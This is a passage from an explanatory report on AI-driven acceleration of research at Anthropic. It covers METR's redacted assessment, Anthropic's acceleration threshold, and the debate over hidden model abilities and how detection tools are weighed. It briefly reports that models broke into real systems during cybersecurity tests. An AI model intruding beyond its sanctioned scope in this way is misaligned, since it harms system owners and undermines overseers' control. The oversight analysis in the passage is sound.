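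METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, progress wouldn't necessarily be 12 times as fast. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

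The estimate could be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it covers tasks a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since then. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months.

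Readers can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

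That is a real cost of publishing, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's public position changed as it prepared to sell shares.

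| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August, risk report | Leading indicators show acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October, share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
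| 10 November, second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. It also makes sense for the policy to count expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for clear proof would decide too late.

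The August figure shows how close the judgement was. METR, which had access to a private version of the risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in November that, based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the threshold had been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz says he thinks the doubling should have surprised nobody.

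The benchmark data can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's forecasts might show this, but the company didn't publish them or say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Readers therefore can't tell whether a careful outsider with the same forecasts would agree with Anthropic's decision.

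### Wider margins or evidence from behaviour

Researchers disagree about what developers should do given this much uncertainty. Some think that the less anyone understands a model, the wider the safety margin should be. Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI is falling behind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and says the gap may widen as models grow. If it does, a detection rate measured on last year's model will overstate what the same tool can find in this year's.

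After disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its September system card. It gave its increased uncertainty as the reason. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company also warns investors that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

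The opposing view is that an ability nobody has observed should carry little weight until it shows in behaviour. Anyone can suggest that a model has some hidden ability, and no test could rule out every such suggestion, so a developer that took them all seriously could never release anything. An ability that many motivated users fail to bring out is also hard for a criminal to use.

A METR review published in May 2026 relied partly on evidence of this kind. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the report's evidence didn't support this, because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR accepted the conclusion because its own later tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly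 reported that it had automated such a field.

The absence of public reports of an ability is also a negative test result, and its strength as evidence depends on how likely users were to find the ability. If an ability is useful and easy to trigger, months of use by millions of people will very probably reveal it. If it appears only with an unusual scaffold or a great deal of computing power, users could miss it for a long time. Evidence from public use also comes only after release, and it can't cover models that a company uses only internally.

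Part of the disagreement is about how likely hidden abilities were before the assessment. The table uses the same invented 5 percent false-alarm rate as before.

| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, 60% detection | After a clean scan, 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% |

If releasing a model with the ability would do 100 times as much damage as delaying a safe one, delay is the better choice whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above about 1 percent. Someone who starts at 20 or 50 percent should delay after a clean scan with either tool. In this example, the quality of the tool changes the decision only for someone who starts at 2 percent, who should release the model after a clean scan with the better tool but delay after a clean scan with the worse one.
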